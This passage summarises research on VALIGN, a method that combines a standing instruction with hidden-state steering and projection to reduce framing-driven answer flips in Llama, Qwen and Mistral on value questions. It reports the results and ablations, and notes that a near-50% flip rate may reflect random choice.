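The new method, VALIGN, has three parts. A standing instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency and vividness of the text and rely on its core values. The other two parts alter the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text partway through the network:

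$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (\mathbf{h}^* \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}_i)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i, \qquad \mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original state. Hwang and colleagues obtained the direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ by asking the model which values guide its decisions and recording its state. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far to push the state along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$. The four directions $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ are those along which the state moved most when the time frame or vividness of a text changed. The sum removes the part of the state that lies along them.

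VALIGN lowered the overall flip rate in all three models, by 15 points in Llama, 11 in Qwen and 4 in Mistral. In Llama, the rate for every kind of rewording fell to about 13%, which is lower than the rate for plain paraphrases without VALIGN. The method therefore seems to have made Llama's answers more consistent in general, not only when the framing changed. The flip rate doesn't measure whether the more consistent answers were better.

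Each part of the intervention mattered for some kinds of rewording. Without the step that removes the four directions, Llama's flip rate for short-term and long-term wording was 45.6%, higher than with no intervention. Pushing the state toward the model's stated values helped only when the rewording stressed a value. In those cases, leaving out this step raised the flip rate from 12.8% to 28.7%.

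Telling the models to judge objectively raised overall flip rates to between 51% and 53%. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the instruction amplified the framing effect. But two random answers to a question with two options would differ 50% of the time, so the instruction may instead have made the models' choices close to random.
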